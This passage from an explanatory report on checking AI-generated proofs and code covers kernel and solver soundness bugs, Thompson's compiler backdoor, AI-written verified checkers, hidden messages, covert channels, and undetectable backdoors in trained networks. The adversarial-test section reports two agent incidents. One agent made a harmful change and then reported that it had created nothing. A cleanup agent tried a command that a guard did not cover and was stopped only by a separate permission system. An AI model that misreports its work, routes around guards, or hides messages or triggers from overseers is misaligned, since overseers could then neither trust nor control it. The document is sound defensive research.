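More repairs followed in August. In the notes for version 4.33.0, Lean (2026) lists five soundness faults, two of which affected users of comparator. Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 describe others, including one in how the kernel stored earlier results. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal. Its test never accepted different expressions as equal, but it sometimes rejected equal ones. To save time, the kernel also grouped expressions it had found equal. The test might therefore fail for *A* and *C* at first, but pass after the kernel had confirmed that *A* equals *B* and *B* equals *C*.

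Although *A* and *C* really are equal, a crafted proof used the kernel's changing answers to make two parts of a definition disagree, then derived a contradiction from the mismatch. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the fault, which the company's internal models had helped to find. The repaired kernel stores only the exact pairs it has compared.

Nanoda caught some of these faults and missed others:

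| Fault in Lean's official kernel | What nanoda did with the false proof |
|---|---|
| Missing check in a definition (July) | An old version accepted it because of a different bug |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier ones (August) | Rejected it |
| Wrong test of whether an expression is a proposition (August) | Accepted it because of the same mistake |

Lean (2026) reported in its September notes for version 4.34.0 that AI adversarial testing had found three soundness issues, and that the developers had repaired them and added further defensive checks. AI models can search for flaws on behalf of a checker's developers as well as for a dishonest generator, so it matters which side finds each flaw first.

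Other proof assistants have had similar faults. Rocq (formerly Coq) requires every function used in a proof to stop, because a function that calls itself forever can work like a circular argument. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes a case where the kernel missed such a loop because it didn't check calls between functions that call each other. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, with a section for unfixed ones. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that researchers have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

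### Solvers, translations and parsers

Solvers are much larger than kernels, and Philipp found soundness faults in five solvers. In one test, z3 had to find a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four members. The full set {0, 1, 2, 3} qualifies, but z3 reported that no such set exists. A verifier using this query to search for a dangerous input would have missed it and reported the program safe.

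Programs that check solvers' certificates had faults as well. The widely used checker drat-trim reads numbers with a leading zero as base 8. Suppose a formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, and the file writes the second variable as 010. Drat-trim reads 010 as 8, finds a contradiction, and accepts a refutation of a formula that is easy to satisfy. Philipp found soundness faults in two other proof checkers and reported the new faults to the tools' maintainers on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the maintainers of the solver clasp had fixed both faults reported in it, and the maintainers of z3 had closed all three of their reports and fixed two of the faults.

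A proof can also be valid but refute the wrong formula. Suppose a file assumes that *x* = 1, withdraws this assumption, and then assumes that *x* = 2. Sundance, a new solver, ignored the withdrawal, reported that *x* can't equal both 1 and 2, and supplied a correct proof. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because it received only Sundance's version of the problem. A checker therefore has to read the original file and confirm that the proof applies to it.

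The same problem arises one layer earlier, when the verifier translates a program into formulas. Philipp knows of three faults in Verus's translation that let an ordinary program prove a false statement. In these cases z3's result is correct for the formulas it receives, so checking that result does not reveal the fault.

A checker can make the correct decision and still report the wrong result to the user. Philipp introduced errors into the AI-written checkers to test whether verification would detect them. Verus accepted one version that printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, because the checker's original correctness proof covered its decision but not its message. Philipp then extended the correctness proof to the choice of message, but users still have to trust the code that prints it.

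### Run-time systems and hardware

Lean's run-time system manages memory for every program written in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a test of lean-zip, the AI-written version of zlib that de Moura reported on. The tester, a Claude agent, received the code without its theorems and documentation so that it would not know the code was verified. It searched for crashes in more than 105 million automated test runs.

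It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults outside it:

- The archive reader, which nobody had verified, believed the size stated in a file without comparing it with the file's real size. A misleading file could make the program run out of memory and crash.
- The run-time system miscalculated the space for an extremely large array because a sum overflowed. It reserved too little memory, and the program could then write beyond it.

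The archive reader could have had its own specification and proof. The array fault was more serious because it affected every version of Lean at the time, and no theorem about lean-zip could have ruled it out.

A run-time fault can also affect proofs, because Lean's official kernel uses the same run-time system. In version 4.33.1 the developers fixed a counter that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The overflow corrupted the kernel's memory, and an attacker could have built on this to prove a contradiction. Nanoda was safe because it does not use Lean's run-time system. The developers also replaced an old version of GMP, a library for calculating with very large numbers, because its bugs could lead to unsound results in rare cases.

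Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how convincing the result of such a fault can look. Lean marked the security company's short "proof" as checked, although it was nonsense. The kernel's rules were sound, but a basic function that extracts parts of a text was faulty. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

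Hardware faults are rarer but do occur. In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor divided some numbers incorrectly, and the mistake cost Intel $475 million. A user who doesn't trust the processor can recheck a stored proof on a different make. Philipp's threat model leaves out attacks on the hardware, the operating system and the computer that builds the checkers.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

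People usually compile a new version of a compiler with an older one. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained how this can hide a backdoor. Suppose someone alters a compiler's machine code so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles one particular program, and copies the whole alteration into any new version of the compiler it compiles. Every new version then carries the alteration, even if the source code is clean.

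If such a compiler built a proof checker, neither reading the checker's source code nor proving it correct would reveal the problem. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely write themselves, however much they check its source.

David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from another source. Suppose *S* is a compiler's source code and *A* is the suspect machine code that supposedly came from it. Wheeler's method first confirms that *A*, when it compiles *S*, produces an exact copy of itself. It then has three steps:

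1. Compile *S* with the second compiler, which gives a program *B*.
2. Compile *S* again with *B*, which gives a program *C*.
3. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

*A* and *B* will contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if *A* is a faithful compilation of *S*, both do exactly what *S* describes, so they must produce the same output from the same input. *C* is then identical to *A*. If *A* contains an alteration that isn't in *S*, *C* lacks it, so the comparison fails.

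The second compiler can be slow or old, as long as it translates *S* correctly and does not contain the same hidden alteration. The compiler that *S* describes must also produce the same output every time it is given the same input, or a harmless difference will look like an attack. In a 2009 dissertation, Wheeler proved that the method works under these conditions, applied it to GCC, and used it to detect a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

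A match shows only that *A* corresponds to *S*, so someone still has to examine *S* for backdoors. If an untrusted AI model wrote both compilers, it could have put the same alteration in each, and the comparison would succeed.

### Checkers written by AI agents

Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* is an attempt to remove as many layers as possible from the trusted computing base. AI agents, mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every theory, proof and line of code. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. The work on each checker went roughly as follows:

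1. Agents wrote a specification in Isabelle. After a review by the person and by other agents, the system froze it so that the agents implementing it could not change it.
2. Agents wrote a checker in Isabelle and proved it sound. Isabelle then generated a slow reference checker from it.
3. Other agents wrote a fast checker in Rust and proved it sound with Verus, using a copy of the specification that follows the Isabelle version line by line.
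4. A separate agent repeated every test and proof from a clean start, because an agent's evidence about its own work did not count.
5. A manifest listed everything that users still had to trust, and a tool rejected the work if the manifest did not match the code.

The system accepts a solver's answer only if a verified checker accepts a certificate for it. But the fast checkers' proofs depended on Verus, which relies on the solver z3, so the agents extended z3 to write a certificate with every "unsatisfiable" answer. They collected all 3,726 queries that Verus had sent to z3 for 20 Rust packages, including the three fast checkers. The system certified every one, and translation validation confirmed the last step in producing each query.

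A second checker that does not depend on Verus also approved each certificate. This matters because the first checker was approving evidence of its own correctness, which would prove little alone. Both the fast checker and the Isabelle reference checker accepted the certificates for 3,710 queries. The other 16 queries concerned numbers represented as strings of bits and went through a separate chain built in Isabelle. Certifying all the queries took about as long as the original verification.

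The agents did similar work for answer-set programming, in which a user describes a problem as rules and a solver looks for solutions. Security researchers use it to search for attacks on communication protocols, where "no solution" can mean that no attack exists within the limits of the search. Both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs from the solver clingo, and 31 other runs produced no valid proof.

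Verification did not make the checkers slow. On large files, the fast verified checker for LRAT certificates matched the speed of the fastest unverified one when each used a single processor core. With eight cores, it took 38% of the unverified checker's time.

The agents wrote about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust for the fast checkers. People have to review about 2,500 lines of specification and about as many in the Verus copy. Including the parsers, the output code and the tools that enforce the rules, about 15,000 lines must still be trusted, in addition to Isabelle, Verus and the compilers.

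The figure of 3,726 is weak evidence about other people's software, because about 95% of the queries came from the three checkers themselves and the rest came from small examples that Philipp or an agent had written. The certificate format supports only what those programs needed, so a query about text strings, for example, gets no certificate.

No person read the trusted parsers either. When a reviewer introduced 18 deliberate mistakes into the parser for bit strings and floating-point numbers, the agents' tests missed 15 of them. Three of the 15 would have made the checker unsound. The agents added 101 tests, which now catch all 18.

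### An adversarial test

Philipp also tried to make the system certify false claims. Philipp first planned to have AI agents deceive the system, but their safety training led them to refuse or stop. One agent made a harmful change before it stopped, yet wrote in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp then used a fixed list of planted defects, each designed to get a passing verdict for a false claim.

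The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, and the translation validator stopped every attack on the step it covers. The test revealed six gaps, all in the unverified tools and procedures that enforce the rules, such as those that protect specifications and compare the manifest with the code. After repairs, the system stopped every defect on the list. But Philipp knew what was on the list when designing the repairs, so they might not stop a new variant. A backdoor that the specification permits would also pass every check.

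The enforcement tools also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could deliberately disable them. This is a realistic concern even if the agent is not hostile. When one guard blocked the deletion of leftover test files, the cleanup agent tried another command that the guard did not cover, and a separate permission system stopped it. Philipp leaves it to future work to move these protections out of the agents' reach.

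### What a second checker adds

Lean (2026) encourages people to write independent kernels because disagreements between kernels expose bugs that running a single kernel would miss. In one comparison, Philipp's two LRAT checkers gave the same verdict on all 14,555 test cases, including about 3,200 that they had to reject. The comparison still revealed six differences in how their parsers read files, and the agents then settled on a single definition of the format.

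A second checker adds less protection the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each wrongly accepts one false claim in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both accept about one false claim in a million. If they share a tenth of their errors, both accept about one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as many.

Separate authors often make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment that Philipp cites, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

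The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, shows a similar pattern. In late November 2026, Lean listed results for 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel rejected all of them, but nine other checkers each accepted between one and six. Six of those nine, written in five programming languages, accepted the same invalid proof. Some of the six have similar names and may share code, so they probably didn't all make the mistake independently.

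In July, Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, was missing the same check as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Nanoda's developer wrote a separate program in another language, yet in August it had the same mistake about propositions.

These probabilities also depend on false claims arriving at random. A generator that searches for flaws can target both checkers at once, as happened with the Collatz disproof. Needing a flaw in each makes its task harder, but only if users keep both checkers up to date.

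In Philipp's system, one family of AI models wrote both checkers in each pair, and the agents that wrote the fast checkers had read the Isabelle versions. The second checker still protects against coding mistakes. It also protects against many faults in the tools, because the two soundness proofs depend on different software and different compilers build the two programs. It gives much less protection if both checkers contain the same misreading of a standard, or if the reviewers share the misunderstanding. Philipp suggests using a different model family to write one checker in each pair.

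A hostile model could also plant the same flaw in both checkers. The soundness proofs would expose a flaw in the verified parts, whoever wrote them. The proofs don't cover the trusted parsers or the code that prints the verdict, so having an independent author write those parts would add the most protection.

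## Can a checked artifact still hide a message or a trigger?

Many different artifacts usually satisfy the same specification, and the generator chooses which one to hand over. A hostile generator could use this freedom to hide a message in the artifact's text for someone who later reads the file. It could also make the artifact leak information while it runs, or give it a trigger, a rare input on which it behaves differently. Ruling out one of these dangers does not necessarily rule out the others.

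### Counting the bits

If *N* artifacts would pass the check, the generator's choice among them can carry at most log₂ *N* bits. Suppose a sorting program has ten places where the generator can pick either of two options and keep the proof valid, such as two names for a variable or two orders for a pair of steps that don't affect each other. If the ten choices are independent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 programs pass, so the choice can carry 10 bits. A hundred such programs could carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text. The message also needs a reader who knows the encoding, such as another copy of the same model that later works on the same files.

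A tool outside the generator's control can remove such choices by rewriting every program in a standard form. It might number the variables in order of appearance and arrange independent steps by a fixed rule. If it turns all 1,024 programs into the same text, the choice among them can't pass any bits through to that text.

No tool can convert all programs with the same behaviour to one standard form, because it would have to decide whether any two programs behave alike, and Rice's theorem rules that out. A tool can do this for controllers with finitely many states, because each behaviour has a smallest machine that is unique except for the names of its states, and the tool can number the states by a fixed rule.

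Putting an artifact in a standard form does not remove choices that affect its behaviour. For example, the alternating arbiter can start with client 1 or client 2. Both versions meet the specification but produce different outputs, so each has its own smallest machine, and the choice between them can still carry one bit. To remove that bit, the specification must state which client goes first. The artifact carries no message only if the specification determines every output and the standard form determines the text. Even then, the generator could send one bit per task by choosing whether to deliver anything.

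The certificate can often hold a much longer message than the artifact can, because one claim can have an enormous number of valid proofs. Philipp's tests included LRAT proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied leaks from running programs long before anyone worried about AI models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without letting the program pass the data to its owner. A program that gives wrong answers leaves the customer with evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

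| Channel | Example |
|---|---|
| Storage | The program creates a temporary file, and its owner checks whether the file exists. |
| Legitimate | The program encodes data in the bill, which its owner has to see. |
| Covert | The program varies how heavily it uses the computer, and another program measures the effect. |

Restricting the form of the bill can reduce that leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson notes that eliminating it is much harder. The covert channel in the example is noisy and may be slow, but codes from information theory can still get a message through reliably as long as the effect on the computer isn't zero.

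Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson considers it impractical because even a harmless-looking request to the operating system can leak data. He instead proposes masking, in which the customer decides everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For instance, the customer calculates the bill from published prices, and the program can refuse the job but can't change the bill. For a covert channel, the operating system has to enforce the agreed pattern, perhaps by slowing the program down. Where this takes too many resources, Lampson suggests limiting how much information the channel can carry.

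Lampson also requires a confined program to keep no memory between calls, since it could otherwise collect data and hand it over later. Many narrow agents can't meet this condition. An arbiter with a deadline, for example, has to remember which requests are still waiting.

### Noninterference

To prove that a program doesn't leak, people need an exact definition of a leak. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied one. They say that one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. In their model, users send commands to a machine, and the condition is:

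> Deleting all of the first group's commands from any sequence of commands must not change the output that any user in the second group sees.

Suppose the first group can create, change and delete a file that did not exist at the start. If the group's commands don't interfere with a certain user, the machine must always report to that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever the group has done.

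Noninterference is a property of programs whose inputs and outputs are each labeled secret or public. It means that any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, even if their secret inputs differ.

Ordinary correctness doesn't imply this, because a contract applies to each run separately. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives an example that also shows why refinement is not enough. A system holds a secret bit *h* and may freely output 0, 1 or the value of *h*. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing. Suppose a generator supplies a program that always outputs *h*. The program is a valid refinement, because the original system allows all its behaviours, but it reveals the secret.

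No single run exposes the fault, since the original system could also have output 1 when *h* was 1. The leak appears only when someone compares a run where *h* is 0 with one where *h* is 1. Clarkson and Schneider therefore distinguish two kinds of requirement:

- A trace property is a set of allowed runs. A program satisfies it if every run of the program is in the set.
- A hyperproperty is a set of allowed sets of runs. A program satisfies it if the complete set of its runs is one of them.

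Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and so is the requirement that the average response time over all runs stay below one second. Whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

Some hyperproperties survive refinement because removing runs from an allowed set always leaves another allowed set. One example is observational determinism, which requires the system to look deterministic to anyone who sees only public information. The system that freely outputs 0, 1 or *h* fails this stricter test because it can give different outputs for the same public input. Someone who plans to let an untrusted generator fill in the details should start from a specification that passes the test, since a valid refinement of it can't introduce a leak of this kind.

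Noninterference covers only what is defined as an output in the formal model. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users may also learn things in ways outside their model. The constant-time property of cryptographic code extends noninterference by including branches and memory addresses among the outputs.

### Checking two runs as one

The verifiers for single programs reason about one run at a time, but a simple construction lets them check noninterference. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, join the program to a copy of itself. The method has three steps:

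1. Copy the program, give every variable in the copy a new name, and run the copy after the original.
2. Assume that the public inputs of both are equal.
3. Prove that their public outputs are equal at the end.

In this example, *x* is a public input, *s* is a secret input and *y* is the public output. The variables of the copy have a prime mark:

```
y  := x + s;      y  := y - s
y' := x' + s';    y' := y' - s'
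```

The precondition is *x* = *x*′ and the postcondition is *y* = *y*′. Working backwards from the postcondition, the verifier gets *x* + *s* − *s* = *x*′ + *s*′ − *s*′, which simplifies to *x* = *x*′. This is the precondition, so the program passes, although *y* briefly depended on the secret. A simpler analysis that only tracks which variables were computed from a secret would reject it.

If the generator leaves out the subtractions, the condition becomes *x* + *s* = *x*′ + *s*′. The solver can refute it with *x* = *x*′ = 0, *s* = 0 and *s*′ = 1, which gives the two runs that reveal the leak.

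Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that if at most *k* finite runs are always enough to show a violation, people can check the requirement as an ordinary safety property of *k* copies running side by side. For example, suppose a system splits a secret into *k* shares, which together reveal it, and must never release all of them. It might release one share per run, so a violation can take *k* runs to show. For some requirements no fixed *k* is enough, so this method doesn't apply.

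Self-composition compares outputs at the end, so a program that runs forever for some secrets can pass. An observer could then learn something about the secret from whether the program finishes. A separate proof that the program always stops prevents this leak, and verifiers such as Dafny normally require one.

Noninterference does not protect against a trigger in a public input. The property is defined by comparing runs with the same public input, so if one run contains the trigger, the other does too, and both misbehave in the same way.

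### A sound checker that misbehaves

Philipp analyses these gaps in a proof checker from the system of AI-written checkers described earlier. Its frozen specification for LRAT proofs is a soundness theorem:

> If the checker accepts proof *P* for formula *F*, then *F* is unsatisfiable.

The theorem doesn't require the checker to accept anything, and it doesn't mention any output other than the verdict. A checker could therefore contain either of two faults and still satisfy it:

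| What the checker could do | Theorem that would exclude it |
|---|---|
| Reject valid proofs when a file contains a hidden trigger | Completeness: the checker accepts every valid proof. |
| Copy its input to an extra output | The verdict is the only thing the checker outputs. |

Philipp did not build either backdoor, and argues from the wording of the theorem and from what each safeguard checks. Beyond the theorem, only 14 worked examples and the benchmarks test whether the checker accepts valid proofs. Other tests show that a program can be changed to reject more and still pass verification. Philipp's tools made small random changes to verified code, and 96 of the 492 changed versions that compiled still passed. Of those 96, 32 rejected more than the original.

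Selective rejection never makes the checker certify a false claim, but it can still do harm. A company that installs a security update only when the checker accepts its proof could miss an update if the generator deliberately causes the checker to reject the proof.

Even soundness and completeness together leave a choice:

| | Valid proof | Invalid proof |
|---|---|---|
| *F* is unsatisfiable | Must accept | May accept or reject |
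| *F* is satisfiable | Can't occur | Must reject |

An invalid proof of a true claim can't mislead anyone about *F*, but the checker's response could still carry one bit. To prevent this, the theorem has to state that the checker accepts a proof exactly when it follows the rules of the format. People would then have to review those rules as part of the specification. The Isabelle specification for LRAT is currently only 26 lines long. The theorem would also need to allow for limited memory, because a real computer can't accept arbitrarily large proofs.

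The theorem about extra outputs requires a model of every place the program can write, including files and the network. It still doesn't cover timing, which can carry a message because checking a longer proof usually takes longer. The caller can mask this channel, in Lampson's sense, by reporting every verdict after the same fixed delay.

### Undetectable backdoors in trained networks

If a specification determines every output, a proof that the artifact meets it also rules out triggers, because the proof covers all inputs. Tests can't do this, since even if the trigger is a single 64-bit number, trying every possible value at a billion per second would take about 585 years. But people train neural networks for tasks where they can't write down the right output for every input, so no such specification exists for these tasks.

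In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) illustrate this gap with a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The company returns an accurate network but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount.

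A backdoor of this kind is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results:

| Networks covered | What the inspector can examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only its answers to chosen inputs | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. |
| Networks with one hidden layer and randomly chosen features | The whole network and its training data | Certain lattice problems are hard or, for ReLU networks, a problem called sparse PCA is hard. |

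Lattice problems involve finding short distances in a regular grid with many dimensions, and they underlie much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Sparse PCA involves finding a weak pattern that appears in only a few of many noisy variables. If someone found a fast algorithm for either problem, the proof of undetectability based on that problem would fail.

The backdoor that works for any classifier uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who reads the network's code may notice the added signature check, but still can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored network differs from the original.

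In the networks with random features, the dishonest trainer changes only how the random numbers are generated. A proof that the trainer ran the agreed training program on the agreed data would therefore not rule out a backdoor. The proof would also have to show that the random numbers were generated correctly, or the bank would have to supply them.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 backdoor based on lattices gives the trainer little advantage, because people without the key can efficiently find stronger misleading inputs. Their own backdoor works in deep networks and lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than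 chance at telling a backdoored network from a clean one.

That result requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the 2022 method to modern image classifiers. In one test on images of blood cells, the backdoored network kept its 98% accuracy on ordinary images. When the trigger was added, it gave the attacker's chosen answer for 96% of images from one class, compared with 19% for a clean network.

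*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can affect training only through the labels of the training examples. It proves that if such an attacker can install a trigger rule, a defender with as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training procedure. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could recover the rules that the attacker could install. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to obtain. The result also doesn't apply to a generator that writes the network's weights directly.

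A sound verifier still cannot certify a backdoored network as robust if every input has a slightly altered version that gets a different answer, because no valid certificate exists. But these results limit what users can establish without the generator's help. If an efficient program could certify most honest networks by examining only the finished network, it could also distinguish them from backdoored ones, which it would never certify. The 2022 theorem rules this out for the networks it covers. The certificate would have to come from the generator, and a cautious user would have to reject any network without one, including honest ones.

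### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the network's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this protects against changes to the input that are much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can plan a larger change, and adding more noise to counter this makes the network less accurate. An attacker could also corrupt the answers for all inputs near a chosen one, so that averaging them doesn't help.

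Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, instead ask the model about random inputs that together determine the answer. They illustrate the idea with a program that should add and subtract modulo *n* but is wrong on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To calculate *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and makes three calls:

1. Calculate *x* + *u*.
2. Calculate *y* − *u*.
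3. Add the two results.

With *n* = 10, *x* = 3, *y* = 4 and *u* = 9, the results are 2, 5 and 7, and 7 is the right answer. The user never asked for 3 + 4, so an error at that input did no harm. All three calls are right about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

Their methods for trained models aim to return essentially the same answers whether or not the original model had a backdoor. This standardises the model's behaviour, much as a standard form standardises text. The methods need only the model's answers, not its code.

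The methods work only when the true answers have a suitable structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function or to a shallow decision tree. This assumption is about the task, not the supplied model, so a dishonest trainer can't make it false. But nobody has shown that tasks such as reading text or recognising faces have such a structure. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every possible distribution of data. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

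### The cost of each defence

The available defences protect against different dangers:

| Defence | Message in the text | Leak during a run | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification that determines every output | Little effect | Prevents extra leaks through those outputs | Excludes it for those outputs |
| Standard form | Removes the choices it covers | No effect | No effect |
| Deleting the certificate after the check | Removes any message in the certificate | No effect | No effect |
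| Noninterference proof | No effect | Prevents leaks of secrets through the outputs in the model | No effect |
| Limits on inputs and outputs | No effect | Limits the amount | Leaves fewer possible triggers and limits the harm |
| Building the artifact again independently | Removes the generator's message | Removes the generator's choices | Removes the generator's choices |

A specification that determines every output forces people to settle details they may not care about, and it can exclude good artifacts.

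Converting a program to a standard form may remove helpful names and comments or undo optimizations. The generator's proof may also no longer apply to the rewritten program. Someone then has to adapt the proof or check the conversion by translation validation.

A sceptic can't recheck the proof once the certificate is deleted. The owner can run several independent checkers before deleting it, or instead keep the proof where no AI model can read it.

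Noninterference proofs have to handle two copies of the program. For a controller with as many possible states as the forklift specification, this raises the number of possible states from about 8 million to about 70 trillion. Tools don't have to visit each state separately, but the proof can still become much harder.

Limits on outputs are simpler to enforce, but they restrict what the artifact can do. A controller that can put a valve in any of four positions once a second could send 2 bits a second, or 172,800 bits a day, to anyone who watches the valve. Letting it move the valve only once an hour reduces this to 48 bits a day, but makes the controller respond much more slowly.

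Limiting inputs makes it easier to search for triggers. If a controller without memory receives only the temperature in whole degrees from 0 to 99, an engineer can test all 100 inputs. If the controller stores its last five readings, there are 10 billion combinations to test.

In independent re-synthesis, another tool builds the artifact again from the specification without seeing the generator's version. This protects against the widest range of dangers, because people never deploy anything the generator wrote. For controllers, they could use a conventional synthesis tool such as ltlsynt, but they would lose much of the benefit of the general model. In the *Natural Synthesis* experiment, ltlsynt would have produced no replacement for at least 170 of GPT-5.5's solutions.

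Conventional tools cannot write most programs, so a second AI model would have to. That model's choices could also carry messages or create triggers. Using a model from a different developer makes a shared hidden aim less likely, but the second model's program still needs the same checks.

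## What is gained and lost by deploying narrow tools instead of the general model?

Much of what makes a tool easy to check also makes it less useful. A general model in charge of a valve could read an engineer's note that the pipe is under repair, while a verified controller with two sensor inputs can't receive the note. In return, the controller comes with a guarantee that nobody can give for the general model. Researchers have proposed several versions of this trade-off, which differ in what people deploy and how much of it they want proved.

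### Three proposals

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is the oldest of the three and doesn't depend on proofs. Drexler argues that people don't need a single general agent to get the benefits of advanced AI. They could instead use comprehensive AI services, a large collection of task-focused systems that together cover everything a general agent could do. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep growing. The systems that develop AI stay separate from the products they deliver, as a generator is separate from its artifacts.

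Developers can limit the information, memory and computing power that each service receives, test it separately, and have independent systems check its work for faults. Drexler argues that a service can stay focused on its task without a formal specification. A translator, for example, may draw on broad knowledge of the world and still only translate.

*Provably safe systems* proposes much stricter requirements. People would write the specification with AI's help, and AI would write the code and a proof that it meets the specification, but never the program that checks the proof. Special hardware would run only programs that have a valid proof. The paper predicts that most of these programs will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. A neural network might discover a method, which a language model or an analysis tool would then turn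 into ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a tool extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add, and researchers used Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, bring this proposal and several others under one definition. A guaranteed safe system needs three components:

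- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The definition doesn't restrict how the AI works, so people could keep using a general model that nobody understands, as long as the verifier approves each output before it takes effect.

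| Proposal | What people deploy | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI services | Many task-focused systems, including neural networks | Limits on each system, tests, and independent systems that check its work |
| Provably safe systems | Mostly ordinary programs | A proof about each program, and hardware that runs nothing without one |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Any AI whose behaviour or outputs the verifier has approved | The world model, the specification and the verifier |

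Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The training data and the design of the AI contain hidden assumptions about the world. |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Causal models from machine learning, which people test against their own models |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
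| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |

A sorting function comes close to level 5, because its contract covers only its input and output. But a requirement never to injure anyone needs a world model, because the same command to a machine can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another.

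### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple also designed a programme to build such systems at ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme has £59 million of funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described the goal as a general-purpose AI workflow that produces specialised agents and planning tools for physical systems controlled by software. These agents and tools would come with quantitative guarantees and outperform existing operations. An AI "gatekeeper" would find and reduce the risks. Possible uses included energy networks and clinical trials.

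The plan reserved £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning capabilities for this workflow. ARIA cancelled that part before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon without a dedicated team, and thought the selection would probably have produced no winner.

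Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, explained in May 2026 that the original plan had been replaced and the £18 million had gone to tools for writing, storing and checking mathematical models, specifications and proofs. AI agents can now write software much faster than people can verify it, and existing proof tools were built for human users. One planned tool is a shared database that can require a valid proof before it accepts a change. Others would help people review specifications and assumptions, which the guarantee increasingly depends on as AI takes over the proofs.

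The programme's original political aim was to use successful demonstrations to build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only through verifiable gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks international agreement is less likely to come in time, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, is evidence that this can work. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

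ARIA's first change supports the case for narrow tools, since general models have become good generators without special training. The second makes adoption harder, because if no agreement requires people to use verified tools, the tools' benefits have to outweigh their drawbacks.

### Tasks without a usable specification

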